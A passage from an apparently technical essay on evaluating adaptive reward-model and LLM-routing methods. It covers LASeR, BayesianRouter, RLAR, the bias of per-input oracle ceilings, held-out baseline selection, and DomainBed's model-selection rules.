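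The choice of test questions leaves more doubt. With test sets of 556, 1,000 and 3,182 questions, the standard error of the difference between two policies' average scores is about 1.0 point if their errors are independent, and 0.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The lead of 1.19 points could therefore shrink considerably on other questions of the same kind. Determining how much would require a question-by-question comparison, which the published scores do not allow.

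### What LASeR's gain comes from

The last two rows of the table are useful as partial controls. For the frozen selector, Nguyen and colleagues trained the bandit on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, then trained a new policy on the reasoning tasks without updating the bandit further. The average fell by only 0.08 points, so the gain does not seem to depend on the bandit learning during the run.

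The bandit in the final row, Exp3, keeps one running score for each reward model and does not use the prompts. It did as well as LinUCB. This makes sense because the reasoning data came in shuffled batches, and the average of 16 random questions from one dataset looks much like the average of another 16, so LinUCB had little to match on. A third bandit, which uses a small neural network to process the prompts, averaged 76.83, but a lead of about half a point over Exp3 is weak evidence of matching.

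Neither control removes both matching and timing, because the frozen selector can still react to the prompts and Exp3 can still change over time. A fixed mixture with the same usage shares would remove both, but Nguyen and colleagues did not run one. Their results are still easiest to explain if the bandit mostly uses the better reward models and mixes them.

The benefit of mixing reward models is uncertain. On the reasoning tasks, random choice scored 1.12 points above the average single reward model with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.10 above it with Mistral-7B. The comparison is also uneven, because random choice took longer to converge and so trained for 25 iterations, compared with 10 for LASeR and the single reward models.

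The WildChat batches were grouped by category, such as creative writing or mathematics, which gave LASeR more information for choosing a reward model. It used Qwen for about half of the mathematics prompts and favoured OLMo and Eurus for creative ones. A GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to those of policies trained with single reward models in 56.3% to 66.7% of comparisons. Its win rate against random choice was 78.3%, higher than against any single reward model.

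Random switching probably hurt performance on this task, so a large win over it does not prove that matching helps. The usage shares show that LASeR treated the categories differently, but without a run that assigns the same choices to the wrong categories, it is unclear whether this improved the policy.

### BayesianRouter and the best reward model in hindsight

Wu and Lu developed BayesianRouter partly to fix weaknesses they saw in LASeR. It chooses a reward model for each pair of answers instead of for each batch, and it starts with information about where each reward model is strong. To get this information, they ran four reward models on 50,402 pairs with known preferences and trained a small language model to predict which reward model would judge a given pair correctly.

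During policy training, BayesianRouter keeps a probability distribution over the weights that predict each reward model's usefulness. For every pair, it randomly draws one set of weights for each reward model and uses the one with the highest predicted usefulness. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, explores more when the distributions are wide. As in LASeR, a low training loss counts as success.

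Wu and Lu's results let us check their claim to beat the best reward model in hindsight. In the next table, the best and worst are the highest and lowest of the four single reward models on each benchmark. The standard errors are for the difference from the best. They are calculated assuming that each test item is either won or lost and that the two policies' errors are independent.

| Benchmark | Test items | BayesianRouter | Best single | Lead over best | Standard error | Lead over worst |
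|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 805 | 63.23 | 61.86 | 1.37 | 2.4 | 7.21 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 58.75 | 56.25 | 2.50 | 7.8 | 6.25 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 500 | 66.20 | 64.80 | 1.40 | 3.0 | 6.60 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 75.66 | 74.53 | 1.13 | 1.7 | 2.88 |
| MMLU | 2,809 | 57.39 | 57.03 | 0.36 | 1.3 | 1.39 |

None of the leads over the best reward model reaches one standard error. The lead on MT-Bench amounts to two prompts. Comparing the policies item by item would reduce the standard errors, but perhaps not by enough. On GSM8K, BayesianRouter's policy answered 15 more questions correctly. That lead would be significant at the 5% level only if exactly one of the two policies was correct on fewer than about 60 of the 1,319 questions. Two separately trained policies with about 75% accuracy could easily differ on more than that.

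The five wins come from only three training runs per method, so they are weaker evidence than five independent wins would be. One run on general prompts produced the policy tested on AlpacaEval-2, MT-Bench and Chat-Arena-Hard, while GSM8K and MMLU each had a separate run. A lucky run on the general prompts would raise three of the five scores at once. Wu and Lu do not report repeats with new seeds.

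If BayesianRouter had no advantage over four equally good reward models, it would come first in all three runs about once in 125 studies. If only one reward model was competitive, the chance would be one in eight. The second case may be closer to the truth, because one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, was the best on four benchmarks and a close second on the other. The hindsight comparison also works against the new method, so its true leads could be somewhat larger than the table shows. The results suggest that BayesianRouter is at least about as good as the best reward model in the pool, but do not establish that it is better.

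The leads over the worst reward model are larger, and the one on AlpacaEval-2 is about three standard errors. These leads depend more on which reward models were in the pool than on the method. The same reward model came last on every benchmark, with one tie, and was also the least accurate when Wu and Lu tested all four on pairs with known preferences, so a user with those data would have had no reason to choose it.

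In the same tests, GRM-Llama3.2-3B had the highest overall accuracy, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, which produced the best single-model policy on GSM8K, had the highest accuracy on mathematics. A sensible rule set in advance could therefore have picked the reward models that turned out best in this study. But this observation also relies on hindsight, and the overall lead was only 0.3 points in one of the two tests, so the rule might do worse with another pool of reward models.

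### How much of BayesianRouter's gain is matching

Wu and Lu also trained two reduced versions of their method. Without the initial knowledge, the method scored below the best single reward model on all five benchmarks. With the initial knowledge but no learning during training, it beat that model on two benchmarks and lost on three. The full method scored 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than this frozen version, an apparent gain from adapting during the run. Each version again had one run per training set, so much of that gain could be noise.

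In another experiment, the researchers measured the choices more directly. They trained on 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2 with known preferences, rather than generating new answers, and counted how often the chosen reward model labelled a pair correctly.

| Who labels the pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B for every pair | 87.65% |
| BayesianRouter without learning during training | 87.92% |
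| BayesianRouter | 88.23% |

If the same choices of reward model were assigned to random pairs, the expected accuracy would be the average of the four models' accuracies, weighted by how often each was used. That average can't exceed the best model's 87.65%. BayesianRouter's 88.23% therefore suggests some real matching of models to pairs, although the difference is only 17 pairs. Always using GRM-Llama3.2-3B would have achieved about 85% of BayesianRouter's improvement over random choice.

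Wu and Lu conclude that more accurate choices alone explain the better policies. The results support this for the comparison with random choice, but less strongly for the comparison with the best reward model, where 17 better labels would have to account for a 1.49-point lead on AlpacaEval-2.

### Why LASeR did worse in the second study

In Wu and Lu's experiments, LASeR scored 0.53 to 5.00 points below the best single reward model on all five benchmarks. On average, it did about as well as a reward model picked at random and kept throughout. These results seem to contradict those of Nguyen and colleagues, but the two studies differ in several ways.

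Their pools have no reward model in common. Nguyen and colleagues scored each answer by the probability that chat models assigned to it, while Wu and Lu used models trained as reward models. The starting policies were also different. LASeR originally trained for ten passes through its data, and Wu and Lu trained for one. A single pass through GSM8K gives fewer than 500 batches to learn from, and the original version of LinUCB has 4,096 weights to estimate for each reward model.

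Wu and Lu report that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. If so, LASeR was hardly adaptive in their runs, and its result would depend mainly on which model it happened to pick. LASeR's five scores are all within 1.3 points of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B's, which would fit this explanation, but the usage shares that could confirm it are missing. A team testing its own method also has less reason to tune a rival carefully. The second study shows that LASeR can fail to find the best reward model, but not that the gains in the first study were due to chance.

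### RLAR and the effect of a different pool

The RLAR experiments by Feng and colleagues raise a further problem, because the adaptive method could use tools that the baselines lacked. Its agents could write programs to check mathematical answers and code, while each baseline had to judge every task with one reward model.

| RLAR's lead in average score over | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
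| The policy before training | 3.92 | 18.04 |
| The worst single reward model | 24.44 | 17.91 |
| The best single reward model | 1.84 | 1.31 |
| The best single reward model on each benchmark | 0.32 | −1.23 |
| A hand-written rule for each type of task | 8.17 | 2.76 |

The paper's headline gains of about 10% and 62% are relative to the untrained policies in the first row. RLAR's lead over the policy trained with the best single reward model, GPT-5 as a judge, is much smaller, and a few questions account for a large part of it. Two of the nine benchmarks are mathematics competitions with 30 questions each, so one question changes the overall average by 0.37 points. With each starting model, RLAR's policy answered two more of these 60 questions than the policy trained with the GPT-5 judge. That difference accounts for 0.74 points of RLAR's lead, which is 1.84 points with one starting model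 and 1.31 with the other. Feng and colleagues do not report repeat runs with new seeds.

The hand-written rule is the most informative of these controls because it matched rewards to tasks without any agents. It used exact checking for mathematics, test cases for code, a mixture of two scores for translation, and one reward model for chat. With Qwen3-8B, this rule reached 44.40, within 1.5 points of the GPT-5 judge and far ahead of the other four single reward models. Much of the benefit in that setting seems to come from having a suitable checker for each type of task. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same rule left the policy worse than before training.

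Feng and colleagues also replaced RLAR's selector with a random choice among its tools, and performance fell on almost every benchmark. This control uses the right set of tools, but it is easy to beat because some tools work for only one type of task. Random selection can, for example, grade a mathematics answer with a translation score. A better control would shuffle the selector's choices only among queries of the same type. That would show whether choosing a tool for each query improves performance beyond choosing one by task type.

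A separate test measures reward model selection without policy training. For each of 400 RewardBench 2 questions, a language model read the question and the candidate answers and picked one of 50 reward models to judge them. The choice succeeded if that reward model clearly favoured the right answer. Choosing at random succeeded 78.39% of the time, and always using the leading single reward model succeeded 87.19% of the time. The success rate was 88.19% with GPT-4o as the selector, 88.69% with GLM-4.6 and 90.44% with GPT-5.1, or about 4, 6 and 13 more successes out of 400 than the leading reward model.

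No policy here could gain from mixing, so the result for GPT-5.1 is some evidence of matching. But the leading reward model may not have been the best of the 50 on these 400 questions, and the best in hindsight could have come closer to 90.44%. GPT-5.1 may also have worked out the right answer itself and then picked a reward model likely to agree. Asking GPT-5.1 to choose the answer directly, without a reward model, would test that explanation.

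## Upper limits computed by picking the best option for each input

Researchers who propose an adaptive method often want to know how much room for improvement remains, and they usually estimate it with a per-input oracle, a hypothetical selector that takes the best observed result for each input. Nobody could use this selector in practice, because it has to see every option's result before it chooses. When results depend partly on chance, the oracle's score is too high an upper limit for real selectors, because luck helps determine which option it picks for each input.

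Most of the evidence comes from research on choosing a program for each problem (algorithm selection) and choosing a language model to answer each prompt (language-model routing). Neither field involves training policies with reward models, so the numbers below show how the error arises but not how large it would be in a reward-model study.

### Placing a selector between two baselines

In algorithm selection, the programs are called solvers, the problems are instances, and the per-input oracle is the virtual best solver. The usual baseline is the single best solver, the one with the best average performance. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a 2014 competition in propositional satisfiability (SAT), where a solver must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The best of the 35 solvers solved 77% of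 the 300 instances. Choosing the best solver for each instance would have raised this to 92%.

Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, rate a selector by how much of the gap between the two baselines remains:

$$\text{remaining gap}=\frac{m_{\text{selector}}-m_{\text{virtual best}}}{m_{\text{single best}}-m_{\text{virtual best}}}$$

Here m is a total to be minimized, such as running time. A perfect selector scores 0, and one that only matches the single best solver scores 1. A score above 1 means that always running the single best solver would work better than using the selector. The share of the gap closed is 1 minus this score. The 2017 competition reversed the scale, with 1 for the virtual best solver, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

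The share of the gap closed does not show how large the gap was. In one 2017 scenario, the virtual best solver was 265 times as good as the single best. In another, which involved choosing machine-learning algorithms, it was only 1.02 times as good. Closing half the gap would be a large gain in the first scenario but a negligible one in the second.

Researchers also define the single best solver in two ways. The competitions chose it in advance, using the training instances. Bischl and colleagues define it as the solver with the best average performance across all instances. If those include the test instances, the solver is chosen in hindsight. Suppose a selector scores 80 on the test instances and the oracle scores 90. If the solver that led on the training instances scores 70 on the test instances, the selector has closed 50% of the gap between that solver and the oracle. If another solver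 scores 72 on the test instances and becomes the baseline instead, the selector has closed 44% of the gap.

### Why copies of one solver seem to help

Many solvers make random choices, so their running time on the same instance varies between runs. Researchers typically run each solver once per instance and take the shortest time as the virtual best solver's result. *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) illustrates the resulting bias with a hypothetical pool of n copies of a single solver. Choosing among identical copies can't improve performance, so any apparent gain is due to bias.

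Running times of solvers that use random local search roughly follow an exponential distribution. The probability that one run takes longer than t is then e^(−λt), and the mean time is 1/λ. The shortest of n independent runs takes longer than t only if all n of them do:

$$P(\min_i T_i>t)=\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^n=e^{-n\lambda t}$$

The minimum of n independent, exponentially distributed runtimes with rate λ is also exponentially distributed, with mean 1/(nλ). If the solver needs 700 seconds on average, the virtual best of 20 copies seems to need 35.

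Other distributions give larger or smaller errors. For a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k, the same calculation multiplies the mean by n^(−1/k). Setting k = 1 gives the exponential distribution, and a smaller k makes very long runs more common.

| Copies of the solver | Apparent mean time, k = 1.5 | k = 1 (exponential) | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 25% |
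| 5 | 34% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 22% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% | 0.25% |

A selector picks one solver and runs it once, so the right upper limit on its performance is 700 seconds. The minimum applies when a user with 20 processors starts all 20 copies at once and stops when the first one finishes, which takes 35 seconds on average.

### The size of the error with real SAT solvers

Cameron and colleagues then measured the bias with solvers from the SAT competitions. They ran each of 21 randomised solvers 50 times, with different seeds, on each of 50 randomly generated instances. They stopped any run after 5,000 seconds of processor time and counted each unsolved run as 50,000 seconds, a common penalty in this field.

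To imitate normal practice, they drew one of each solver's 50 runs on an instance and took the shortest of the drawn runs. Their corrected version first finds the solver with the best average over all 50 runs on the instance, then draws one run from that solver. They repeated both procedures on 10,000 resampled sets of instances to see how uncertain the results were.

| Baseline | Average penalised time (seconds) |
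|---|---|
| Usual virtual best solver | 5,961 |
| Corrected virtual best solver | 8,367 |
| Single best solver | 21,350 |

The usual method gives a gap of 15,389 seconds between the best single solver and the best solver for each input. About 16% of that gap, or 2,406 seconds, is luck that no selector could reproduce, so a perfect selector would appear to close only 84% of it. A selector that averaged 10,000 seconds would have closed 74% of the gap by the usual measure and 87% once the luck is removed. Cameron and colleagues found that the bias grew with the number of solvers in the pool and shrank when they averaged more runs before choosing the best solver.

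The corrected ceiling may still be slightly optimistic, because the same 50 runs are used both to choose the solver and to score it. If all 21 solvers were identical and had exponentially distributed running times, the lowest of their 50-run averages would fall about 25% below the true mean. Real solvers differ a lot, so the remaining error is probably far smaller.

The bias also varies between datasets. Earlier selectors had closed 95% of the usual gap on one set of random SAT instances and 26% on another. The bias must have been smaller than 16% on the first set, because a selector could not have closed 95% of the gap if 16% of it was out of reach. On the second set, a correction of 16% would raise the selector's share only from 26% to about 31%, so most of the shortfall there must have another cause.

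### The same error with language models

Routing studies face the same problem, because language models sample their answers. Let p_k be the probability that model k answers a given prompt correctly. If the models' errors are independent, the per-input oracle counts the prompt as solved with probability

$$1-\prod_k(1-p_k)$$

A router that chooses one model can achieve at most the largest p_k, where p_k is model k's probability of success. The upper limit computed by picking the best model after seeing the outcomes equals this value only if some model is certain to succeed or at most one model has any chance.

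The oracle's score can be far above what any router could achieve. In the earlier example, four models each have a 70% chance of answering any prompt correctly, so no router could average more than 70%. With one answer from each model on each of 400 prompts, the best single model in hindsight scores about 72%, and the oracle scores 99.2%. A study reporting these numbers would seem to show that a better router could gain up to 27 points.

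The same error could arise with policies trained on different reward models. For the four equally good reward models whose policies average 74.0, suppose that each policy gets the same 10% of test questions right or wrong by an independent coin flip, and that all four agree on the rest. A per-question oracle would get about 94% of the coin-flip questions right instead of 50%, raising its score by 4.4 points. In the original example, picking one overall winner raised the score by only 0.8 points. Adding test questions would make the single pick more reliable but leave the oracle's 4.4-point gain unchanged, because the oracle would also benefit from luck on each added question.

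### One router measured against two ceilings

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on a common set of prompts and models. In one of its two settings, routers chose among 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each. The prompts came from 15 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition. Li and colleagues trained the routers on 70% of the prompts, tested them on the other 30%, and averaged the results over five random splits.

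Both upper limits are computed by choosing models in hindsight. The lower one uses the most accurate model on each dataset for all of that dataset's prompts. The higher one, the per-prompt oracle, uses the best model for each prompt. The last two columns show how much of the gap between the best single model and these limits each router closes.

| Selector | Average accuracy | Share of gap to best model per dataset | Share of gap to per-prompt oracle |
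|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.01 | 0% | 0% |
| RouterDC | 61.33 | −131% | −28% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 | 45% | 10% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 | 63% | 14% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 | 76% | 16% |
| Avengers | 71.94 | 77% | 17% |
| Best model per dataset | 73.10 | 100% | 22% |
| Per-prompt oracle | 91.64 | | 100% |

Avengers sorts the training prompts into 64 clusters of similar text and, for each new prompt, uses the models that did best on the nearest cluster. It can appear to have nearly solved the problem or to have made little progress, depending on which upper limit it is compared with.

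The 77% is also uncertain, because choosing the best model for each dataset benefits from luck too. Qwen3-8B and Intern-S1-mini each solved 76.67% of the 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On the test splits, which each contain only 18 of these problems, Intern-S1-mini led by 5.6 points, and the lower ceiling includes that lead. Over all 11,480 prompts, choosing the best model for each dataset beats Qwen3-8B by 3.92 points, compared with 5.09 on the test splits.

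The higher ceiling is harder to interpret. Five datasets where a model picks from a short list of answers account for just over half of the gap between the two ceilings. On GPQA, which has difficult science questions with four options each, the best model scored 59.33% and the oracle 97.00%. But 20 models guessing independently at random would give an oracle score of 99.7%, so 97% is poor evidence that the models know different things.

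Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to routers failing to find the few models that can answer a hard prompt. On 11.9% of the test prompts, at most three models were right, and Avengers answered only 24.6% of these prompts correctly. Some of the models' correct answers were probably luck. If 20 models each have a 5% chance of answering a prompt correctly, exactly one will be right 38% of the time, and a router can't predict which. Li and colleagues sampled answers at a low temperature, which makes them less random, so luck could account for only a small share of these correct answers.

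They also use the oracle to judge how many models a pool needs and find that each addition helps less than the one before. An added model can never lower the oracle's score, and even a second copy of a model already in the pool would raise it if its answers vary between runs. The oracle alone therefore can't show that a larger pool is better for a real router.

### How much of the gap a router could close

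Luck is only one obstacle. A model may reliably succeed on a prompt where the others fail, and yet nothing in the prompt may reveal this. Write Y_k for the observed result of model k (1 if correct, 0 if not), p_k(x) for its chance of answering prompt x correctly, and f(x) for whatever the router can tell about the prompt. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k Y_k\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k p_k(x)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \mathbb{E}[p_k(x)\mid f(x)]\big]\;\ge\;\max_k\mathbb{E}[p_k(x)]$$

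The first quantity is the usual oracle score, and the second is that score with the effect of luck removed. The third is the highest score any router could achieve with the information it has, and the last is the true score of the best single model. If f(x) is only the name of the dataset, the third quantity is the long-run score from using the best model for each dataset.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much luck raises the accuracy of an oracle that picks the best model for each prompt. They collected ten answers from each of nine models to each of 5,000 test prompts, and counted a model as correct on a prompt if most of its ten answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% with single answers to 81.7%, and it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router. Luck therefore seems to explain little of that lead on this benchmark.

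A majority vote is an imperfect correction, however, because it counts a model that succeeds 60% of the time as always right and one that succeeds 40% of the time as always wrong. The first error raises the upper limit and the second lowers it, so the true value could be above or below 81.7%. The method Cameron and colleagues used for SAT solvers would instead average each model's ten results on a prompt and take the highest average.

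The rest of the gap proved hard to close. *The Routing Plateau* covers 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The top five methods were nearly tied. One of the simplest methods ranked among the top three on every benchmark. It finds the training prompts most similar to a new one and uses the model that did best on them.

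Good routers often chose different models for the same prompt, in up to 70% of cases, but their accuracy typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points because each router's gains on some prompts roughly offset its losses on others. The researchers suggest that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and predict poorly which will succeed on a particular prompt.

To see whether better training would help, they increased the number of training prompts from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger model to represent the prompts, and trained that model along with the router. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points but left them 13.27 points below the oracle. The simple similarity method reached the same average with the larger dataset and model, without the extra training. These results make it unlikely that more of the same kind of data will close the gap,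 though they don't prove that it can't be closed. The researchers propose giving routers more than the prompt, such as the beginning of each model's answer.

### When routing loses to the best single model

A large gap doesn't guarantee that a router will gain anything. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Routeability Before Routing* with 66 models on four benchmarks. They chose the best single model on the training prompts and compared it with a router on held-out prompts, over 30 random splits. The router predicted each model's score from numerical representations of the prompt and picked the model with the highest prediction.

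| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle's lead (points) | Median share of models tied for best | Router's lead (points) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 72.2 | 20.0 | 36% | +1.6 | +8.1% |
| GPQA | 80.3 | 19.3 | 55% | −2.4 | −13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.3 | 9.1 | 76% | −1.3 | −14.7% |
| IFEval | 95.1 | At most 4.9 | 88% | −1.4 | −32.4% |

The router did worse than the best single model on three of the four benchmarks. GPQA and Omni-MATH have almost the same room for improvement, yet the router beat the best single model on only one of them. Omni-MATH, a mathematics test, gives partial credit, so fewer models tie for the best score and the data give more information about which model to choose.

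The last column also shows that the gap measure can be misleading. IFEval, a test of following instructions, has by far the worst percentage, but the router lost more points on GPQA. IFEval's percentage looks worse because its gap is so small. That percentage also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 47.7 percentage points.

Even the gain on Omni-MATH is uncertain. The 30 splits reuse the same prompts, so they are not independent experiments. Resampling prompts instead gave the router a lead of 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.5. After correction for the nine tests in the same group, the p-value was 0.09.

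Changing the ceiling reversed one of their results. They picked eight of the 66 models in two ways, taking either the eight strongest or eight with different patterns of success on Omni-MATH. When each router was compared with an oracle restricted to its own eight models, the router with the varied pool had a gap 2.2 points smaller. When both were compared with one oracle for all 66 models, its gap was 8.0 points larger, which means that its answers scored 8.0 points lower. The varied pool looked better by the first measure because its own ceiling was about 10 points lower. A researcher who chooses a pool to minimize the gap to its own oracle can end up with a worse system.

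Routers must also handle kinds of prompts missing from their training data. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) removed one source dataset at a time from the training data and tested routers on it. Their score subtracts a penalty for the cost of each answer and averages the results over 13 penalty levels. The baseline is the single model that performed best on the remaining training data, so choosing it requires no test results.

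| Selector | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Most similar training prompts | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Avengers-Pro | 0.6662 | 0.7439 |
| Small neural network | 0.6755 | 0.7564 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.7674 |

All four routers in the table represent each prompt by its meaning. The similarity method did well on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it was no better than the best single model. When its training data included the same dataset, at least 95% of the 100 nearest prompts came from that dataset, so the method could succeed largely by recognising the task. Without that dataset, the nearest prompts came mostly from one other source, which was often a poor guide. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, still beat the best single model on both benchmarks, so routing prompts from unfamiliar tasks is difficult but possible.

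Torti and colleagues improved most routers by representing prompts with the internal activations of a language model instead. The similarity method then scored 0.7007 on RouterBench and 0.7731 on SPROUT, above the best single model on both. They chose which layer to read after exploring the RouterBench results, so the gain on RouterBench may include some selection bias. SPROUT is the cleaner test, and the method beat the best single model there by 0.016.

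## Choosing the baseline on one set of data and reporting on another

Torti and colleagues chose a layer on one benchmark and tested it on another. Researchers can do the same with baselines by picking the best and worst reward models on one part of the data and reporting their scores on another. Algorithm-selection competitions use this method, called held-out selection, when they pick the single best solver on the training instances, and the corrected AutoML comparison used it for Orcetra's own models.

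For reward models, the procedure has five steps:

1. Before scoring any policy, assign the test questions and the training seeds at random to a selection part and a reporting part.
2. Train a policy with every reward model on the selection seeds, and score all the policies on the selection questions.
3. Name the reward models with the highest and lowest averages, and record the names.
4. Train policies with those two reward models and with the new method on the reporting seeds, and score them on the reporting questions.
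5. Publish these scores under the recorded names, even if the "worst" reward model now beats the "best".

Researchers also need to tune the new method on questions separate from the ones used for reporting. Otherwise, they remove the selection bias from the baseline's score but not from the new method's.

### What each split removes

In the four-model example with one training run each, seed noise of 0.8 points and question noise of 0.67 points together made the best score 1.07 points too high on average. The next table shows how much of that excess remains with each kind of split.

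| What is new in the reporting part | Luck left in the best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.07 |
| Questions only, half the test for each part | 0.53 |
| Training runs only | 0.44 |
| Questions and training runs | 0 |

New questions leave the luck of the training run in place, and new runs leave the luck of the old questions.

Choosing on one benchmark and reporting on another tests whether the choice carries over to a different task. In the invented table at the start, reward model D came first in maths and last in chat. Researchers who chose on maths and reported on chat would pick D and then publish the lowest chat score in the pool. That drop would reflect a real difference between the tasks. If the claim is about a fixed set of benchmarks, splitting the questions within each one is better. A claim that a reward model is good in general should also hold on benchmarks that weren't used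 to choose it.

### Four reward models with ten seeds each

Suppose researchers have four reward models, can train ten policies with each, and have a test set so large that only seed noise matters. Scores from single runs again have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. In an equal pool, all four reward models have a true score of 74.0. In an uneven pool, their true scores are 74.5, 74.0, 74.0 and 73.5.

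| Procedure | Training runs | Names the wrong best (uneven pool) | Reported best (equal pool) | Reported best (uneven pool) | Standard deviation (equal pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and report on all ten seeds | 40 | 14% | 74.26 | 74.52 | 0.18 |
| Choose on five, report on the other five | 40 | 26% | 74.00 | 74.36 | 0.36 |
| Cross-fitting | 40 | 26% in each half | 74.00 | 74.36 | 0.29 |
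| Choose on five, then retrain the best and worst five times | 30 | 26% | 74.00 | 74.36 | 0.36 |
| Choose on ten, then retrain the best and worst five times | 50 | 14% | 74.00 | 74.43 | 0.36 |
| Choose on one, then retrain the best and worst five times | 14 | 52% | 74.00 | 74.20 | 0.36 |

The run counts exclude the new method's own runs. The risk of misidentifying the worst baseline is the same as for the best, and the reported worst scores are as far below 74.0 as the best scores are above it.

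The 5/5 split wastes runs because it uses only ten of the 20 policies in its second half, those that belong to the two named reward models. A team that plans ahead can skip the other ten and get the same result from 30 runs. A team that already has all 40 can use them better through cross-fitting. It chooses on seeds 1 to 5 and reports on 6 to 10, then swaps the halves and averages the two reported scores. Each half is then used for both choosing and reporting, but never to report on a choice it was used to make.

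When the two halves select different reward models, which happens 43% of the time in the uneven pool, the cross-fitted average mixes results from both. It estimates how well the rule "take the highest five-seed average" performs, but not how good any one reward model is.

Held-out selection also has a bias of its own if the claim is about the best reward model in the pool. It gives the right average score for whichever model it names, but it sometimes names the wrong one, so

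$$\mathbb{E}[\text{held-out score}]\;\le\;\max_k\mu_k\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\text{highest observed score}]$$

In the uneven pool, the held-out score is 0.14 points below the true best, while the ordinary hindsight score is 0.02 above it. The held-out baseline is therefore slightly too easy for a new method to beat. In a tied pool, the hindsight score is the misleading one. Researchers who have all the runs can report both scores, which on average fall on either side of the true best.

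### Three selection rules in DomainBed

Image classification research shows how claimed gains can change when every method must follow the same selection rule. In domain generalisation, a model trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and must then classify a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Researchers have to choose the learning rate and other settings without using any images of the unseen kind. Many papers did not explain how these settings were chosen, leaving open the possibility that researchers had used the test images.

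Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed, with nine algorithms and seven datasets. One of the algorithms, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is ordinary training on the pooled images. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them by three rules:

- Training-domain validation takes the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
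- Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn and takes the setting with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains.
- Test-domain validation takes the setting with the highest accuracy on a separate sample from the test domain.

They labelled the last rule an oracle and did not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They also allowed it only one evaluation on the test domain per setting, 20 in total, so it could not pick the best-scoring checkpoint within a run. To check whether an algorithm had won only through a lucky random search, they repeated the entire study three times with new settings, seeds and data splits, which required training 45,900 networks.

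| Selection rule | ERM | Highest other algorithm | IRM | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 68.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any rule, but changing the rule moved ERM's average by up to 5.1 points. Using different rules for different algorithms could therefore make a worse algorithm look better. For example, DANN, which tries to make features look alike across domains, scores 1.2 points more with the oracle than ERM does with training-domain validation, although ERM beats DANN when both use the same rule, for all three rules.

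IRM, a method for finding features that predict equally well in every domain, slightly outperformed ERM under the oracle only because of one dataset. On Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is a misleading clue, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points with the oracle but lost by 0.2 with training-domain validation. On the other six datasets it averaged 1.8 points below ERM even with the oracle.

ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Fair tuning can't account for all of that margin, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used a larger network and stronger image augmentation than most earlier papers. Their comparison under equal conditions is better evidence that many of the claimed gains had depended on how researchers ran the baseline.

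### What later work on the protocol found

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an oracle gains over training-domain validation on two larger datasets. The gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points with a separate setting for each test domain. It shrank by 35% to 79% when one setting had to serve three test domains.

They also found a loophole in DomainBed. Researchers can use test results to narrow the range of settings before the official search begins, and the search will still look as if it never used the test data. A reward-model study has the same weakness if its authors first drop the reward models that did badly on the test and then apply a careful split to the rest.

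To save computing time, Yu and colleagues trained each of ten settings once, then retrained only the selected one with two more seeds. This took 12 networks per comparison instead of DomainBed's 60. If the reported average includes the run that led them to select that setting, it still reflects some of that run's luck, so averaging only the two new runs would be less biased.

An oracle can have a far larger effect on tests designed to mislead algorithms. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) extended the DomainBed approach to time series. On three artificial datasets, all nine algorithms scored about 10% with training-domain validation. With test-domain validation, ERM rose to 23.7% and IRM to 54.1%. A paper that reported only the test-domain results could claim a 30-point gain for IRM over ERM, even though guessing would score 50% on these tasks. On the real datasets, IRM did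 worse than ERM.

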